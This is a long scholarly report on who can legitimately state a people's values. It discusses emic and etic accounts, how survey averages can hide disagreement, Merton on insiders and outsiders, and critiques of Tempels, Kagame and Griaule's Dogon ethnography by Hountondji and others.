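# Who can say what a culture's values are: insider statements, outside researchers' profiles and population surveys

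## What it means to state a people's values

To state a people's values is to name a group and claim that its members consider certain things good, important or binding, as in "The Dutch value frankness." Travellers and missionaries made such statements long before social science existed. In the twentieth century, anthropologists, psychologists, governments and philosophers made them in longer and more ambitious forms, such as a book on the thought of one people, a table of scores for dozens of countries, or a speech by a head of government. This report uses "value profile" for any summary of what a group supposedly values, whether it is a list, a ranking, a set of scores or a connected account.

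A Dutch reader who dislikes the sentence about frankness can object on grounds of accuracy, authorship or standing. She can say it is inaccurate because plenty of Dutch people hold their tongues and think it right to do so. Even if it is true, she can object that a foreign visitor picked frankness out of everything he noticed, chose the word, and passed over whatever the Dutch themselves would have put first. That objection concerns authorship, which is whether the people, or identifiable members of it, formulated the profile themselves. If the speaker is Dutch and he is right, she can still question his standing, which is his entitlement to state the values on the group's behalf. This is a working division, not a standard scheme in anthropology or philosophy.

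A statement of a people's values can be accurate, written by members, or made by someone with standing to speak for them, without being all three. An outsider with good data may write an accurate profile that no member helped write. A minister has some standing to speak for the citizens but may be badly wrong about their values. A novelist who describes her people's values is a member and an author, but nobody asked her to speak for the rest. Each question also requires different evidence. Accuracy depends on what members do, say and answer when asked. Establishing authorship requires knowing who talked to whom, who wrote the text and who translated it. Standing depends on some relation between speaker and group, such as an election, an office or consent. Evidence of this is often limited, because few peoples have a procedure for choosing someone to state their values.

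A quick way to check a profile of a people's values is to show it to members and ask whether it is right. Their agreement is some evidence that the profile is accurate, but it is weak evidence if the profile flatters them, and they may also reject an unflattering profile that is true. Agreeing with a profile also does not make members its authors.

### Emic and etic descriptions

The dispute over who can state a people's values is partly about vocabulary. The writer of a profile takes its categories either from the people described or from somewhere else. The American linguist Kenneth Pike called the first kind of description emic and the second etic. Earlier linguists and anthropologists had addressed similar issues, but Pike introduced and formalised the two terms, according to the encyclopedia entry *Emic and etic*.

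He took the two endings from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics describes sounds by a general standard that works for any language, while phonemics describes the differences in sound that affect meaning within one language. The *p* of "pin" comes with a puff of breath and the *p* of "spin" doesn't, so a phonetician records two sounds, but English speakers treat them as one. The puff can change the word in Hindi, where *pal* is a moment and *phal* is a fruit. Phonetic records can be compared across languages, but they can't alone show which differences in sound matter to a Hindi speaker.

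Morris, Leung and colleagues (1999), in *Views from Inside and Outside*, apply the distinction between emic and etic accounts to the study of culture. They define an emic account as one that describes thoughts and actions primarily in terms of the actors' own self-understanding. An etic account uses constructs that apply across cultures. In their examples from research on fairness at work, an emic study of Japanese workplaces might focus on *amae* (roughly, relying on another person's indulgence) and *gimu* (duty or obligation). An etic study might take a country's level on a scale from individualism to collectivism and link it to how often managers reason by the equity rule, under which rewards should be proportional to contributions. The emic study could describe something Japanese employees would know from the inside, but it can't show whether Canadians have more or less of it. The etic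 study allows comparison between countries but may leave out what matters most to the people in it.

Morris and colleagues describe two further differences that go with this one. Emic researchers tend to treat a culture as an interconnected whole, and they usually spend a long time with one group. Etic researchers tend to isolate components, and they make brief, parallel observations of many groups. The association with method is loose, since some researchers have used questionnaires and statistics to study indigenous concepts. A writer who expects a culture to form a single system may mistake what a few members said for everybody's view. This is a standing risk of ethnophilosophy, which presents the shared outlook of a whole people as its philosophy. Mosima (2016) recounts in *Philosophic sagacity and intercultural philosophy* that the Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka dismissed ethnophilosophy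 as a collective mode of philosophising.

"Emic" and "etic" classify descriptions rather than the people who write them, so they do not mean "by an insider" (a member of the group) and "by an outsider". An ethnographer from Chicago who spends years learning what *amae* means to the people who use the word is an outsider writing an emic account. A psychologist in Osaka who scores her own country on individualism is an insider writing an etic one. Sutcliffe, in *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, argues for similar reasons that students of religion should prefer "emic" and "etic". He finds "insider" and "outsider" vague and objects that they commit the researcher to a politics of identity, whereas "emic" and "etic" name a method that several disciplines can use.

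Insiders may not recognize themselves even in a sound emic description. Morris and colleagues warn against using "emic" for any concept peculiar to one culture, because such a concept need not match how the insiders understand themselves. The anthropologist Marvin Harris, who adapted Pike's terms, distinguished the actors' thoughts about themselves, "conscious or unconscious", from the conscious thoughts of the scientifically informed observer. If the actors' thoughts include unconscious ones, an account of those thoughts could be correct and still surprise them. In either version, somebody has to select and arrange the material, so a book built around the Japanese word *amae* is still the ethnographer's account.

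### From a sample to a country score

The population value survey is the most common etic instrument for studying values. Researchers write a fixed questionnaire, translate it, and give it to a sample of people in each country. The sample may be drawn at random from all adults, or it may be matched, for instance by surveying employees of a similar kind in every country, so that researchers don't mistake a difference between bank clerks and farmers for a difference between nations. Respondents might rate how important tradition is to them on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers usually combine several questions on one theme into an index for each person, then average the index across the national sample to get the country score, often giving extra weight to underrepresented groups. Researchers who compare two countries' scores assume measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure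 the same thing in the same way in both countries.

The respondents had little say in this number, because they chose only the marks, while the researchers chose the questions, the scale and the arithmetic. The psychologist John Berry proposed a partial remedy, which Morris and colleagues describe in three stages. Researchers begin with "imposed-etic" concepts, which they bring unchanged from their own culture. They then use emic (insider) knowledge of the other culture to interpret the first results and remove concepts that are unfamiliar or meaningless there, or that cannot be measured equivalently. Finally, they test an explanation using only the remaining concepts, which are called "derived-etic". The procedure should remove many bad questions. It is less clear that it adds good new ones, because it only selects from concepts the researchers already had, and a value that matters greatly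 in one place but has no counterpart elsewhere will be left out.

Averaging can also hide disagreement within a group. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 rate tradition 1, "not at all important", and the other 50 rate it 5, "extremely important". The mean is 3, which stands for "moderately important" on the questionnaire, though nobody in the group holds that view. A second group in which all 100 people answer 3 has the same mean, even though its members all agree. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2 in the first group and 0 in the second, but a ranking of countries by their means leaves it out. The median would not distinguish the groups either, because the two middle answers in the first group are 1 and 5, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint, which is 3.

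The problem is a little worse with two values. If the fifty who rate tradition 5 rate independence 1, and the other fifty do the reverse, both means are 3. The people then look lukewarm about both values in the profile, although each half is passionate about one and indifferent to the other.

The mean is still a correct statement about the group taken together, and comparing means can be informative even where no mean describes anybody. Suppose that a neighbouring country is also split between answers of 5 and 1, but scores 3.5 because 62.5 per cent of its people answer 5. Tradition does have more adherents there. Yet if one draws a person at random from each country, the person from the lower-scoring country will rate tradition higher in nearly one pair in five (0.5 × 0.375, or about 19 per cent). The error arises when one translates the mean back into words. "The X moderately value tradition"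 sounds like a description of a typical X, and here there is no typical X. Members would not recognise themselves in the profile, though they might well agree that they are a people divided over tradition.

The same example shows that an insider can be wrong about her own people's values. A member of the traditional half could sincerely say, in her own words, that her people revere the ways of their ancestors, but this would be false of the other half.

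Countries and cultures also often don't coincide. Nigeria contains Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and many other peoples, and Yoruba also live across the border in Benin. Kurds live in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Surveys are organized by country mostly because governments, sampling lists and official statistics are, and researchers can then blur the two terms. The etic example in Morris and colleagues, for instance, concerns a *country's* level on a *cultural* dimension. If a minority with a mean of 2 makes up a tenth of the population and the majority's mean is 4, the country score is 3.8, which is close to the majority's mean but far from the minority's. Anyone who quotes that score as the values of "the people" is choosing to describe mainly the majority.

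### Merton on insiders and outsiders

Ethnographers and survey researchers have long had reasons to discount each other's work. Critics of ethnography, as Morris and colleagues summarize them, complain that reports on the same people disagree and that ethnographers adopt their informants' misconceptions. Critics of surveys reply that researchers are too distant from respondents to tell how the questions came across. The first complaint reflects a doubt about whether people can describe their own culture reliably. The psychologist David Matsumoto argued in 2005 that what people say about their culture conveys a shared ideology rather than the way they actually live. *To believe or not to believe in verbal reports*, a reply to Matsumoto, accepts that people make mistakes when they describe their own culture, but objects that this does not mean they always do. It adds that scientists belong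 to cultures too, so if membership makes people unreliable, it makes scientists unreliable as well, unless they can somehow stand outside every culture.

The opposite doctrine is that only members can know a group. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1972) examined it in *Insiders and Outsiders*, when advocates of a "black social science" in the United States were arguing for it. He treated their case as the model for similar claims on behalf of a sex, an age group, a religion or a nation. He defines insider doctrine as the claim that members of a group have unique or privileged access to certain kinds of knowledge about it, and that outsiders cannot gain this knowledge because of their social position, however clever or well-meaning they are. He saw a parallel in outsiders' claim that they know better because they are detached. He thought both claims flourish when conflict intensifies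 and groups become more united against each other.

Merton's objection starts from the status set, the sociological term for all the social positions a person occupies at once. A Dutch woman may also be seventy, Catholic, a farmer and a native of Limburg. If only the Dutch can understand the Dutch, then by the same reasoning only women can understand women, and a Dutch man cannot say what Dutch women value. Nor can a young Dutch woman describe the values of the old, or an old Protestant those of Catholics. Each further status that counts reduces the number of people qualified to know. If every new division halved the group, a people of one million would have fewer than a thousand qualified knowers after ten divisions and less than one after twenty. A doctrine meant to protect a people's knowledge of itself would therefore leave no one able to know the people as a whole. Merton concluded that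 insider and outsider doctrines resting on a single affiliation are "necessarily unstable and inadequate".

A defender can answer that not every status counts, so knowing what the Dutch value requires being Dutch but not being a farmer. This is a reasonable reply, but it needs a reason for stopping at nationality. Such a reason is hard to find for values, because men and women, old and young, and believers and unbelievers often differ over what is important, and a profile of the whole people has to get those differences right. The defender could also claim "privileged" rather than "unique" access, which is much easier to defend. A person may understand some things about her people sooner and more fully than a stranger would, and still be poorly placed to see others.

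Merton seems to have wanted something close to this. He gave insiders and outsiders distinctive roles in producing social knowledge, rather than giving either side a monopoly, and described the exchanges and trade-offs between them. Later writers on method have explained what each side contributes. In the study of religion, according to *How to Study Religion?*, insiders can understand the group and its spiritual experience at first hand, while outsiders are shut out of many activities and conversations, probably the most important ones. *Lessons from insiders*, an article on research with victims of crime, lists several advantages of being an outsider. Outsiders can ask naive questions, and some people would rather discuss private matters with a "professional stranger" than with someone from their own circle.

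The line between insiders and outsiders is also less firm than the doctrines require. Mercer (2007), writing about researchers who study their own workplaces, treats it as a continuum with several dimensions, along which a person moves depending on the time, the place, the topic and who else is present. *Learning from the Outsider Within*, by the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986), describes Black women who worked as servants in white American households and were neither fully insiders nor fully outsiders. They became honorary members of the family and saw white elites in ways that their own husbands and the elites themselves could not, but they knew that they could never belong. If Collins is right, some of the best knowledge of what those white families were like was held by women whom no white family would have accepted to speak for it.

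Her example shows the limit of Merton's argument, which was about who can *know* a group. *Lessons from insiders* records the charges, often made together, that outsiders cannot understand the people they study and cannot properly represent those people's interests. Merton's reasoning addresses the first charge. An outsider who has fully answered it, with years of fieldwork and an accurate profile, may still have no right to announce the result in the people's name. Membership alone does not give someone that right either. A lawyer can speak for a client she barely resembles because the client hired her, but the client's own brother cannot if nobody asked him to.

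## Tempels's "Bantu Philosophy" and Hountondji's objection

Placide Tempels, a Belgian Franciscan, worked for years as a missionary among the Luba, in the south of what was then the Belgian Congo. In *Bantu Philosophy* (Tempels, 1959), he told the world, and even the people he described, what they thought, and he did so with unusual confidence. He wrote in Dutch, and a publisher in Elisabethville brought out a French translation in 1945, fourteen years before the English edition. Luba is one of several hundred related Bantu languages spoken across the southern half of Africa. Many of his examples are Luba, but he offered them as evidence of how all speakers of Bantu languages think, and he suspected that "all primitive peoples" thought in much the same way.

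### From greetings to a theory of being

Tempels began by observing that Congolese Christians, and the Europeanised Africans whom the colonists called *évolués*, went back to ancestral remedies and rites when they were ill or in danger. He argued that behaviour can't be universal or permanent unless it rests on a logical system of ideas, so the Bantu must have such a system. He did not expect "the first African who comes along" to be able to explain it, and he gave Europeans the job of finding its elements and arranging them like a Western philosophy. The inference from lasting behaviour to a shared system is doubtful. Europeans have touched wood for luck for generations without sharing a theory of why it would work, and those who do it would give different reasons or none.

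Tempels's fieldwork was better than his inference. He wrote that a European had to learn the language, share feasts, hunts and palavers (hearings at which people argue out a dispute), and listen to people talking among themselves instead of questioning them. The resulting understanding was "far more a matter of experience and of intuition than of study". He also compared words, institutions and customs, and discarded many ideas. In the book he reversed this order, first stating the whole theory as a hypothesis, then giving examples and asking readers to accept the theory if it explained them. One reason he gave was that people kept rejecting his examples with remarks such as "with us this custom is different". Tempels put these remarks down to local colour, though another ethnographer might have used them to find out how widely the theory applied.

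Much of Tempels's evidence comes from everyday speech. People greeted each other with phrases that he translates as "you are strong" or "you have life in you". They commiserated by saying *wafwa ko*, which Europeans translated as "you are dying" and thought absurdly exaggerated. Tempels took it to mean only that the person's strength had dropped. People said that a *bwanga*, a remedy or charm, need not touch the wound, because it strengthens the whole person. They called God the Strong One, and asked God and the ancestors above all for force. He concluded that the supreme value of the Bantu is "vital force", that they consider having as much of it as possible the only real happiness, and that they see every illness, injustice and failure as a loss of it.

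In 1936 Tempels asked his students at Lukonzolwa, on Lake Mweru, to write an essay on what kept pagans from converting. He expected a list of practices, but to his astonishment they all answered that people believed they would die if they abandoned their ancestors' customs. The answer has some value as evidence because it surprised him, even though it came from mission pupils writing for their priest. But it shows that people feared for their lives, a fear they could have without holding any view about the nature of being.

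Tempels still attributed such a view to them. He wrote that in the Greek and Christian tradition a being is "that which is", and strength is something it may have more or less of, whereas for the Bantu a being is "that which is force". A European who studies and exercises improves his abilities but is no more human than before. Tempels thought that for the Bantu, growing stronger increases a person's being, and a curse or an illness can diminish it.

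He also ranked the forces, with God at the top, followed by the founders of the clans, the other dead in order of seniority, the living in order of seniority, and then animals, plants and minerals. In his account, one person, living or dead, can strengthen or weaken another directly. People can also act on animals, plants and things, and through them on each other, which is how he explained charms. A lower force never acts on a higher one of its own accord. When villagers protested that nothing would grow and no children would be born under a chief the government had imposed, he thought they were reasoning correctly from their own principles, because the wrong man could not link the living to the force of the ancestors.

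From this he derived a code of ethics. Whatever preserves or increases the life that God gives is good, and any act that "militates against vital force" is bad. The worst wrong is *buloji*, the deliberate destruction of another's life through ill will or sorcery. Compensation for an injury, even when the offender pays it in goods, is meant to restore the victim's force, which the Luba showed by touching the victim's joints with iron.

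Tempels then made more specific claims about values, which are easier to doubt. He wrote that the Bantu reject lying, theft and adultery, and that they condemn polygamy and child marriage, though he admitted that both were very widespread. In his view, they accepted natural law as the Ten Commandments state it. A people can condemn what many of its members do, and he had heard the Bantu say *i bibi*, "it is bad", hundreds of times with great conviction. But if common practice doesn't count against a profile of a people's values, its writer needs other evidence, and in this passage Tempels names nobody who condemned polygamy. He was also a missionary, and the match between the values he reported and his own religion's commandments is another reason to question his account.

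Tempels described Bantu wisdom as "accepted by everyone", exempt from criticism, and within the reach of any normal adult. If a man neglected it, his neighbours called him *kidima*, someone with too little sense to count as a full person. This makes the claim of unanimity impossible to disprove, because dissenters are not counted as full persons. Yet Tempels recorded a good deal of dissent. Some pagans did not believe in particular remedies, and he found proverbs that questioned their excessive use. Old men complained to him that the young évolués were "men of *lupeto* (money)" and cared for nothing else. If the old men were right, some Bantu now valued money above everything their ancestors had taught. Tempels sided with the elders and thought that Europe had spoiled these young people.

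### Recognition as a test

Tempels did not think the Bantu could have written his book, but he treated their recognition of themselves in it as the test of its accuracy. He wrote that Europeans would be the ones to explain to the Bantu, exactly, how they understood being at the deepest level. He expected that they would "recognize themselves in our words" and answer that the Europeans now knew them completely. On the last page, he called the Bantu who had reacted to his theory the real testimony to its worth.

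Tempels printed one report that Africans recognized their own thinking in his account, and he treated it as important confirmation. Sister Carmela, a missionary in Ituri, in the north-east of the Congo, wrote to him that Africans there never spoke of "vital force". When anyone mentioned it, they replied that it was exactly like that with them, smiled, and told each other, "She knows us." She added that the Hema, Alur and Lendu had the same philosophy as the Bantu. This is weak support, because the listeners were agreeing with a flattering idea that a European had put to them, in a colony where, as a bishop wrote to Tempels in 1946, a "law of fear" seemed to prevail. Peoples whom Sister Carmela distinguished from the Bantu apparently agreed just as readily, which suggests that the idea was general enough for almost anyone to accept. She could have learned more by offering her listeners several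 accounts, some of them false, and seeing whether they picked Tempels's.

Tempels wrote for the people who ran the colony. He said the subject concerned "all colonizers with good will", missionaries most of all, and he called his last chapter "Bantu Philosophy and Our Mission to Civilize". He scolded his colleagues for treating grown men with their own philosophy as blank slates, and urged them to present Christianity as the strengthening of life that the Bantu already sought. His approach was generous by the standards of the colony, but the only role it gave Africans was to agree.

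### Césaire's political criticism

The Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire attacked the book in his *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950). He singled out Tempels's claim that the évolués wanted the whites to respect their full worth as men more than they wanted better material conditions. Hountondji (1983), in *On 'African Philosophy'*, quotes Césaire's reply: "Decent wages? Good housing and food? I tell you these Bantus are pure spirits". Césaire thought that praise for Bantu thought required nothing of the colonists and drew attention away from exploitation.

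Other passages in the book add to this suspicion. Tempels reported that the Bantu ranked the white man as an elder whose force surpassed that of all Africans, a ranking that served white interests. After the revolt of February 1944, évolués in Elisabethville said that they had found the magic that gave the whites their force, and that blacks and whites would now change places. Tempels cited this as proof that they still reasoned by the interaction of forces, but it is at least as easy to read their statement as a desire for power.

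Césaire said that he was attacking the political use of Bantu philosophy, not the philosophy itself. Tempels may have been right that the évolués were bitter that whites treated them as half-wits, but people can want both respect and decent wages. Césaire did not dispute the idea that a single philosophy lay hidden in all the Bantu, which Paulin Hountondji set out to refute.

### Hountondji's argument

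Hountondji (1942–2024), a philosopher from Benin who had studied in Paris, published the first version of his critique in 1970. By then the Paris journal *Présence Africaine* had republished Tempels's book, the Senegalese poet and president Léopold Senghor had praised him, and several African authors had written similar books about their own peoples. Hountondji coined the word "ethnophilosophy" for this kind of writing.

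Hountondji granted that Tempels's motives looked generous. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had described a "primitive mentality" that was indifferent to contradiction, and Tempels wanted to show that African thought was systematic and deserved to be called philosophy. But he addressed his argument to other Europeans. His book discusses Africans without including them in the discussion, and Hountondji calls the African in it "a voiceless face under private investigation". Nobody taking part in such a discussion is in a position to correct the author's account of his subject.

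Hountondji also objected to the assumption that all Bantu held one philosophy "unconsciously and collectively". Writers on African philosophy often call this assumption unanimism. The ethnophilosophers also treated European philosophy as unanimous. To contrast it with Bantu thought, they reduced its long history of disagreement to a single doctrine, the Aristotelian one that Catholic seminaries taught.

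Hountondji's objection to unanimism was also political. El Nabolsy, in *Paulin Jidenu Hountondji, 1942–2024*, an obituary published in the summer of 2025, recalls that Hountondji went to teach in Zaire in 1970. In 1971 its president, Mobutu, began a campaign for African "authenticity", but he also backed American interventions in Angola and traded with apartheid South Africa. Hountondji came to see talk of a people's shared outlook as a cover for groups that wished to crush individual freedom, since anyone who disagreed could be treated as a foreigner or a traitor.

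### Kagame and the missing text

Tempels's distance from the culture was only one problem with his book, and an insider could not fix the others. Alexis Kagame was a Rwandan priest with an exceptional knowledge of the poetry and oral traditions of Kinyarwanda, a Bantu language. In 1956 he published *La philosophie bantu-rwandaise de l'être*, in which he set out to verify Tempels's theory as a Bantu African.

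Kagame worked from the language. Irikefe, in *Ethnophilosophy as Decolonization*, gives an example of Kagame's procedure: a spear and a knife are both instruments, and instruments are things. By generalising in this way, Kagame arrived at four ultimate categories: *umuntu* (a being with intelligence), *ikintu* (a being without it), *ahantu* (place and time) and *ukuntu* (manner). All four words contain *-ntu*, which he took to stand for being in general. Hountondji admired this work. Kagame claimed to describe only Rwanda and its close neighbours, and he noticed how deeply contact with Europe had changed people's views and even their grammar, though he maintained that philosophical principles never change.

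Kagame rejected Tempels's central claim without mentioning him. Tempels had held that force takes the place of being in Bantu thought, and that this makes it radically different from European thought. Kagame called the difference "a slight nuance". He argued that any structure looks static if one ignores its purpose and dynamic if one considers it, and that Bantu and European philosophy each have to deal with both aspects. So two men who knew Bantu languages well had published incompatible accounts of Bantu philosophy.

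Hountondji argued that when interpreters of Bantu philosophy disagree, readers have no original statement of it to go back to, as they do with Hegel or Confucius. Rwandans have proverbs, tales and dynastic poems, but these were not offered as philosophy, so the interpreter has to supply the philosophy himself. In one of Kagame's examples, Europeans were amused that Rwandans, when asked "What is man?", hesitated and then answered that man is man. Kagame explained that the answer was quite logical, because *umuntu* is already an ultimate category and there is no wider class in which a definition could place it. Hountondji wondered whether the question was simply very hard, and thought that the average European would have done no better. Both explanations fit, and the Rwandans who gave the answer left no argument of their own that could show which is right.

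Kagame seems to have seen the lack of authors as a problem, because he supposed that "great initiators" had formulated the principles when they founded Rwandan culture. Hountondji replied that if the philosophy lies in the grammar, it is as old as the language, and nobody can have taught it, since the teachers would already have needed the language. But if somebody did teach it, he argued, it belongs to one period of Rwandan history, and Rwandans may since have abandoned it.

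Hountondji concluded that each "Bantu philosophy" was its author's own philosophy. African ethnophilosophers had ascribed their own theoretical choices to their peoples: "While they were producing, they thought they were simply recounting." This applies to Kagame too. His Rwandan birth gave him a better command of the evidence, the sort of advantage Merton allowed to insiders, but no record of what other Rwandans thought about being and no authority to speak for them. Hountondji even thought that the African authors still wrote for Tempels's European audience. They spoke for a whole continent to win recognition from Europe, and expected only Europeans to challenge them.

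The two accounts are incompatible, so at most one can be right, and the reader can't tell which one, if either.

Hountondji avoided the problem by defining African philosophy as "the set of texts written by Africans and described as philosophical by their authors". The quality of the texts does not matter, and a thesis by an African student on a classical European author counts. The definition excludes Tempels, who was not African, but includes Kagame as a philosopher who mistook his own philosophy for his people's. It also leaves out people who do not write, and el Nabolsy reports that Hountondji thought philosophy in the strict sense was impossible without literacy. Odera Oruka answered this with his interviews with Kenyan sages.

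### Replies and later assessments

Irikefe has written the fullest recent defence of ethnophilosophy. He rejects six objections that critics usually make: that ethnophilosophers write for Europeans, assume unanimity, leave their disputes unsettled, fall short of real philosophy, ignore Africa's present problems, and (in Tempels's case) think in terms of race.

Irikefe points out that Africans have been reading and arguing about Tempels for more than half a century. He regards the title of the last chapter as public relations, meant to reassure Tempels's patrons in Europe. He is right about the reception, but Tempels wrote in the body of the book that he was addressing "colonials of good will", so the evidence for his intended audience does not depend on the title.

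Irikefe has two answers to the charge of unanimism. He says that critics confuse the sources of ethnophilosophy, such as proverbs and folktales, with the arguments that individual authors built on them. He also says that critics assume a group believes something only if all or most of its members do. On what he calls the distributive view, a group can know or believe something through a division of labour, as when its members rely on experts or on traditions that they proclaim in public. This is plausible in some cases, since a country can know how to build bridges although few of its citizens could build one. But the distributive view is hard to attribute to Tempels, who denied that he was reporting the secrets of a few initiates and claimed to have set down "the popular wisdom of the common man".

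Irikefe replies to the objection about the missing text that philosophers have failed to settle free will or the problem of other minds, however many texts they had. But Hountondji had asked only for a way to check what a thinker said. A reader can confirm from Descartes's books that he said the mind is distinct from the body, even if the books can't settle whether it is. Readers have no comparable way to check whether Tempels or Kagame reported the Bantu correctly.

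Irikefe is more convincing on method. He stresses that Tempels offered a hypothesis, that the Bantu speak and act "as if" beings were forces, and asked readers to judge it by how well it explained Bantu greetings, prayers and institutions. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. The American philosopher David Lewis argued in the same way that other possible worlds are real, so critics can't dismiss the method as unphilosophical. But to show that his explanation was the best, Tempels would have had to compare it with Kagame's, or with the more ordinary hypothesis that the Bantu wanted to be strong and well, as most people do.

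Irikefe also concedes a good deal to Hountondji in this defence. He takes "Bantu philosophy" to mean the claims and arguments that Tempels or Kagame based on the common knowledge of the Bantu. He quotes the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti, who admitted that the "African philosophy" in his own book might be no more than his own philosophising. Hountondji had made much the same point as a criticism. Irikefe also traces the concept of vital force to the French philosopher Henri Bergson. If he is right, Tempels brought his main category from Europe, which would explain why Sister Carmela never heard anyone use it.

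The remaining objections are political. Some critics call ethnophilosophy backward-looking, and Irikefe answers that Africans can't decide what to become while ignoring their past. The philosopher Bernard Matolino had accused Tempels of racialism, the belief that heritable characteristics divide humanity into races, because Tempels attributed reason to Europeans but a theory of magical force to the Bantu. Irikefe replies that Tempels thought Bantu ontology superior to the Western kind, and quotes Tempels's remark that the Bantu live by ideas more than Europeans do. Tempels did write that, but he also wrote that anyone could show the error of the Bantu's reasoning and that only Christianity could fulfil their ideal, so Irikefe's reply seems to overstate his view.

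Meanwhile the word "ethnophilosophy" had changed its meaning. Hallen (2010), in *"Ethnophilosophy" Redefined?*, recounts that it began as a term of abuse, and that at first hardly any African philosopher wanted to risk attracting it. Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo had asked traditional healers in Nigeria how to correctly use the Yoruba words for more and less reliable information. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye asked elders to explain Akan proverbs and combined their ideas into connected positions on God, causality and ethics. He found similar moral values among the Akan, the Yoruba and speakers of Swahili, but denied that Africans shared a philosophy unique to them. From the early 1990s, Hallen says, most philosophers in the field accepted that oral tradition had a place in African philosophy, though perhaps not as its only basis. The word later came to cover Western philosophy too, on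 the argument that if philosophers always take their problems from their own culture, academic philosophy in Europe and America is the ethnophilosophy of the West, and Westerners were wrong to present it as universal.

This use of the word at least treats Africans and Europeans alike, but it does not make anyone representative of their culture. One can call David Hume's work Scottish ethnophilosophy, but many Scots of his day thought him a dangerous infidel.

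Hountondji later softened his own position somewhat. In 2002, according to Hallen, he allowed that "African traditions of thought" could be an important part of African philosophy, provided that philosophers examined them critically. He had also edited a volume on what he called endogenous knowledge, including that of healers and rainmakers. El Nabolsy describes his attitude to this knowledge as neither celebratory nor dismissive, because he wanted scientists to test its claims and disliked research that only recorded them. Scholars still dispute how much he conceded, as Irikefe notes, but he never gave up the demand for critical examination.

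Recent writers still disagree about whether ethnophilosophy did Africans any good. Some of its defenders, such as Ada Agada, value it mainly as a store of concepts on which African philosophers can build. Irikefe goes further and calls it a form of decolonisation, because its authors refused to accept Western standards of knowledge as universal and drew on sources that colonial scholars had pushed aside. This idea of decolonisation, which he takes from the philosopher Veli Mitova, includes the freedom of marginalised people to speak about themselves in their own voices. Kagame and Mbiti fit that description, but Tempels, a Belgian priest who proposed to tell the Bantu what their concept of being was, does not. El Nabolsy sides with Hountondji, for reasons that resemble Césaire's. He thinks African emancipation must begin with tackling economic and political dependency, which "decolonising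 the mind" cannot abolish. In his view, the worst fault of ethnophilosophy is that its authors wrote for foreigners, since a writer who wants foreigners to notice his people will look for whatever makes them different.

### Does the argument apply to values?

Part of Hountondji's objection does not apply to profiles of a culture's values, because most people who publish them do not claim to have found a philosophy. He thought it demeaning to call a people's customary outlook "philosophy" in Africa when nobody would do so in Europe. Hallen observes that Hountondji would not have objected to the same material presented simply as ethnography.

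Hountondji's argument about authorship is also weaker when applied to values. He held that a philosophy needs somebody to state it and argue for it, so a philosophy that no one has ever stated does not exist. But people can hold values without stating them. Parents may put their children's health before their own comfort all their lives without ever saying so, much as Hindi speakers tell *pal* from *phal* without any theory of consonants. The Luba could have prized vital force before Tempels arrived, and Tempels could have been right that they did. He was still the author of the profile, because he chose the term, placed it above every other value, and explained away the people who preferred money.

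Unanimism is as damaging to a value profile as to a philosophy. The distributive view, on which a people can know medicine through its doctors, is of little help here, because a people doesn't value thrift if a few members are thrifty and the rest spend freely. An exception might be a value that courts or rituals uphold whatever individuals feel, but a writer who means this should say that he is describing institutions. Tempels's elders and the young men they despised were all Bantu. He was sure that the majority still thought as the elders did, but he relied on impressions formed over years in mission stations and villages, which are less reliable than a count.

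Checking also remains a problem, although people leave more evidence of their values than of their ontology. A villager would buy a remedy whether he thought that beings *are* forces or only that they *have* force, so the purchase is no evidence of which he believes. By contrast, the claim that évolués cared more about respect than about material conditions could have been tested by asking the clerks or looking at what they demanded from their employers, and the results might have refuted Tempels. The claim that the Bantu value vital force is much harder to refute. Tempels counted every illness, injustice and failure as a loss of force, so only a people indifferent to all of these would be an exception. This may be why the listeners in Ituri agreed so readily.

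Hountondji would have been satisfied if Kagame had transcribed the words of particular sages, because other people could then have examined them and argued with Kagame's interpretation. He was grateful to the French ethnologist Marcel Griaule for recording a Dogon elder in this way, and urged African philosophers to do the same with sages who were still alive. But he added that the thought of a sage who claims to speak for his group "is not necessarily that of all the individuals in that group".

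## Griaule's account of Dogon thought and the later restudy

Marcel Griaule (1898–1956), whom Hountondji thanked for recording a Dogon elder, wanted, like Tempels, to convince Europeans that Africans had a philosophy, and he rated it as highly as those of ancient Greece and India. The Dogon live along the Bandiagara escarpment, a sandstone cliff in Mali. Griaule first went there in 1931, when Mali was the colony of French Sudan, and during the 1930s he described Dogon masks, tools and ceremonies. After the Second World War he published a far more elaborate account, in which a hidden story of creation governed almost everything the Dogon did, and it made him famous. More than forty years later, in *Dogon Restudied*, the Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek (1991) reported that he had asked the Dogon about this account and that they did not know it.

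### Ogotemmêli and the two creation stories

From 20 October to 2 December 1946, Griaule interviewed a blind old man named Ogotemmêli in Sanga, a cluster of ten Dogon villages. Griaule knew little of the language, so a boy called Kogem interpreted. Two years later Griaule published *Dieu d'eau*, known in English as *Conversations with Ogotemmêli*, in which he plays the elder's pupil over 32 sessions. *The Dogon and Malian Uses of Griaulian Ethnology*, an article by two anthropologists in Politika, describes this reversal of roles as partly a literary device, because Griaule kept control of the old man's words and reworded them to suit his purposes.

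Griaule's field notes support the same conclusion. Van Beek (2004) recounts in *Haunting Griaule* that the anthropologist Anne Doquet found the notes to be a jumble of symbols and scraps of myth, whereas in the book each day's revelation leads neatly to the next. She also found that Griaule had drawn out much of the material with leading questions. For instance, he pressed Ogotemmêli on who came to drink the blood of a sacrifice, which assumes that somebody does. In the book, Ogotemmêli seems to send for a stranger, but Kogem later said that Griaule had worked with the elder during three stays before the war. If so, Ogotemmêli had a good idea of what Griaule hoped to hear.

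In Ogotemmêli's story, the god Amma throws a lump of clay that becomes the earth, and the earth is a woman's body. He first tries to unite with her, but this goes wrong and produces the fox. A later union produces the Nommo, a pair of water spirits. With their help Amma makes human beings, and eight ancestors come down to earth with animals, grain and the crafts. Griaule traced this story in the plan of a house, the weaving of cloth, the making of drums and the way a farmer works a field.

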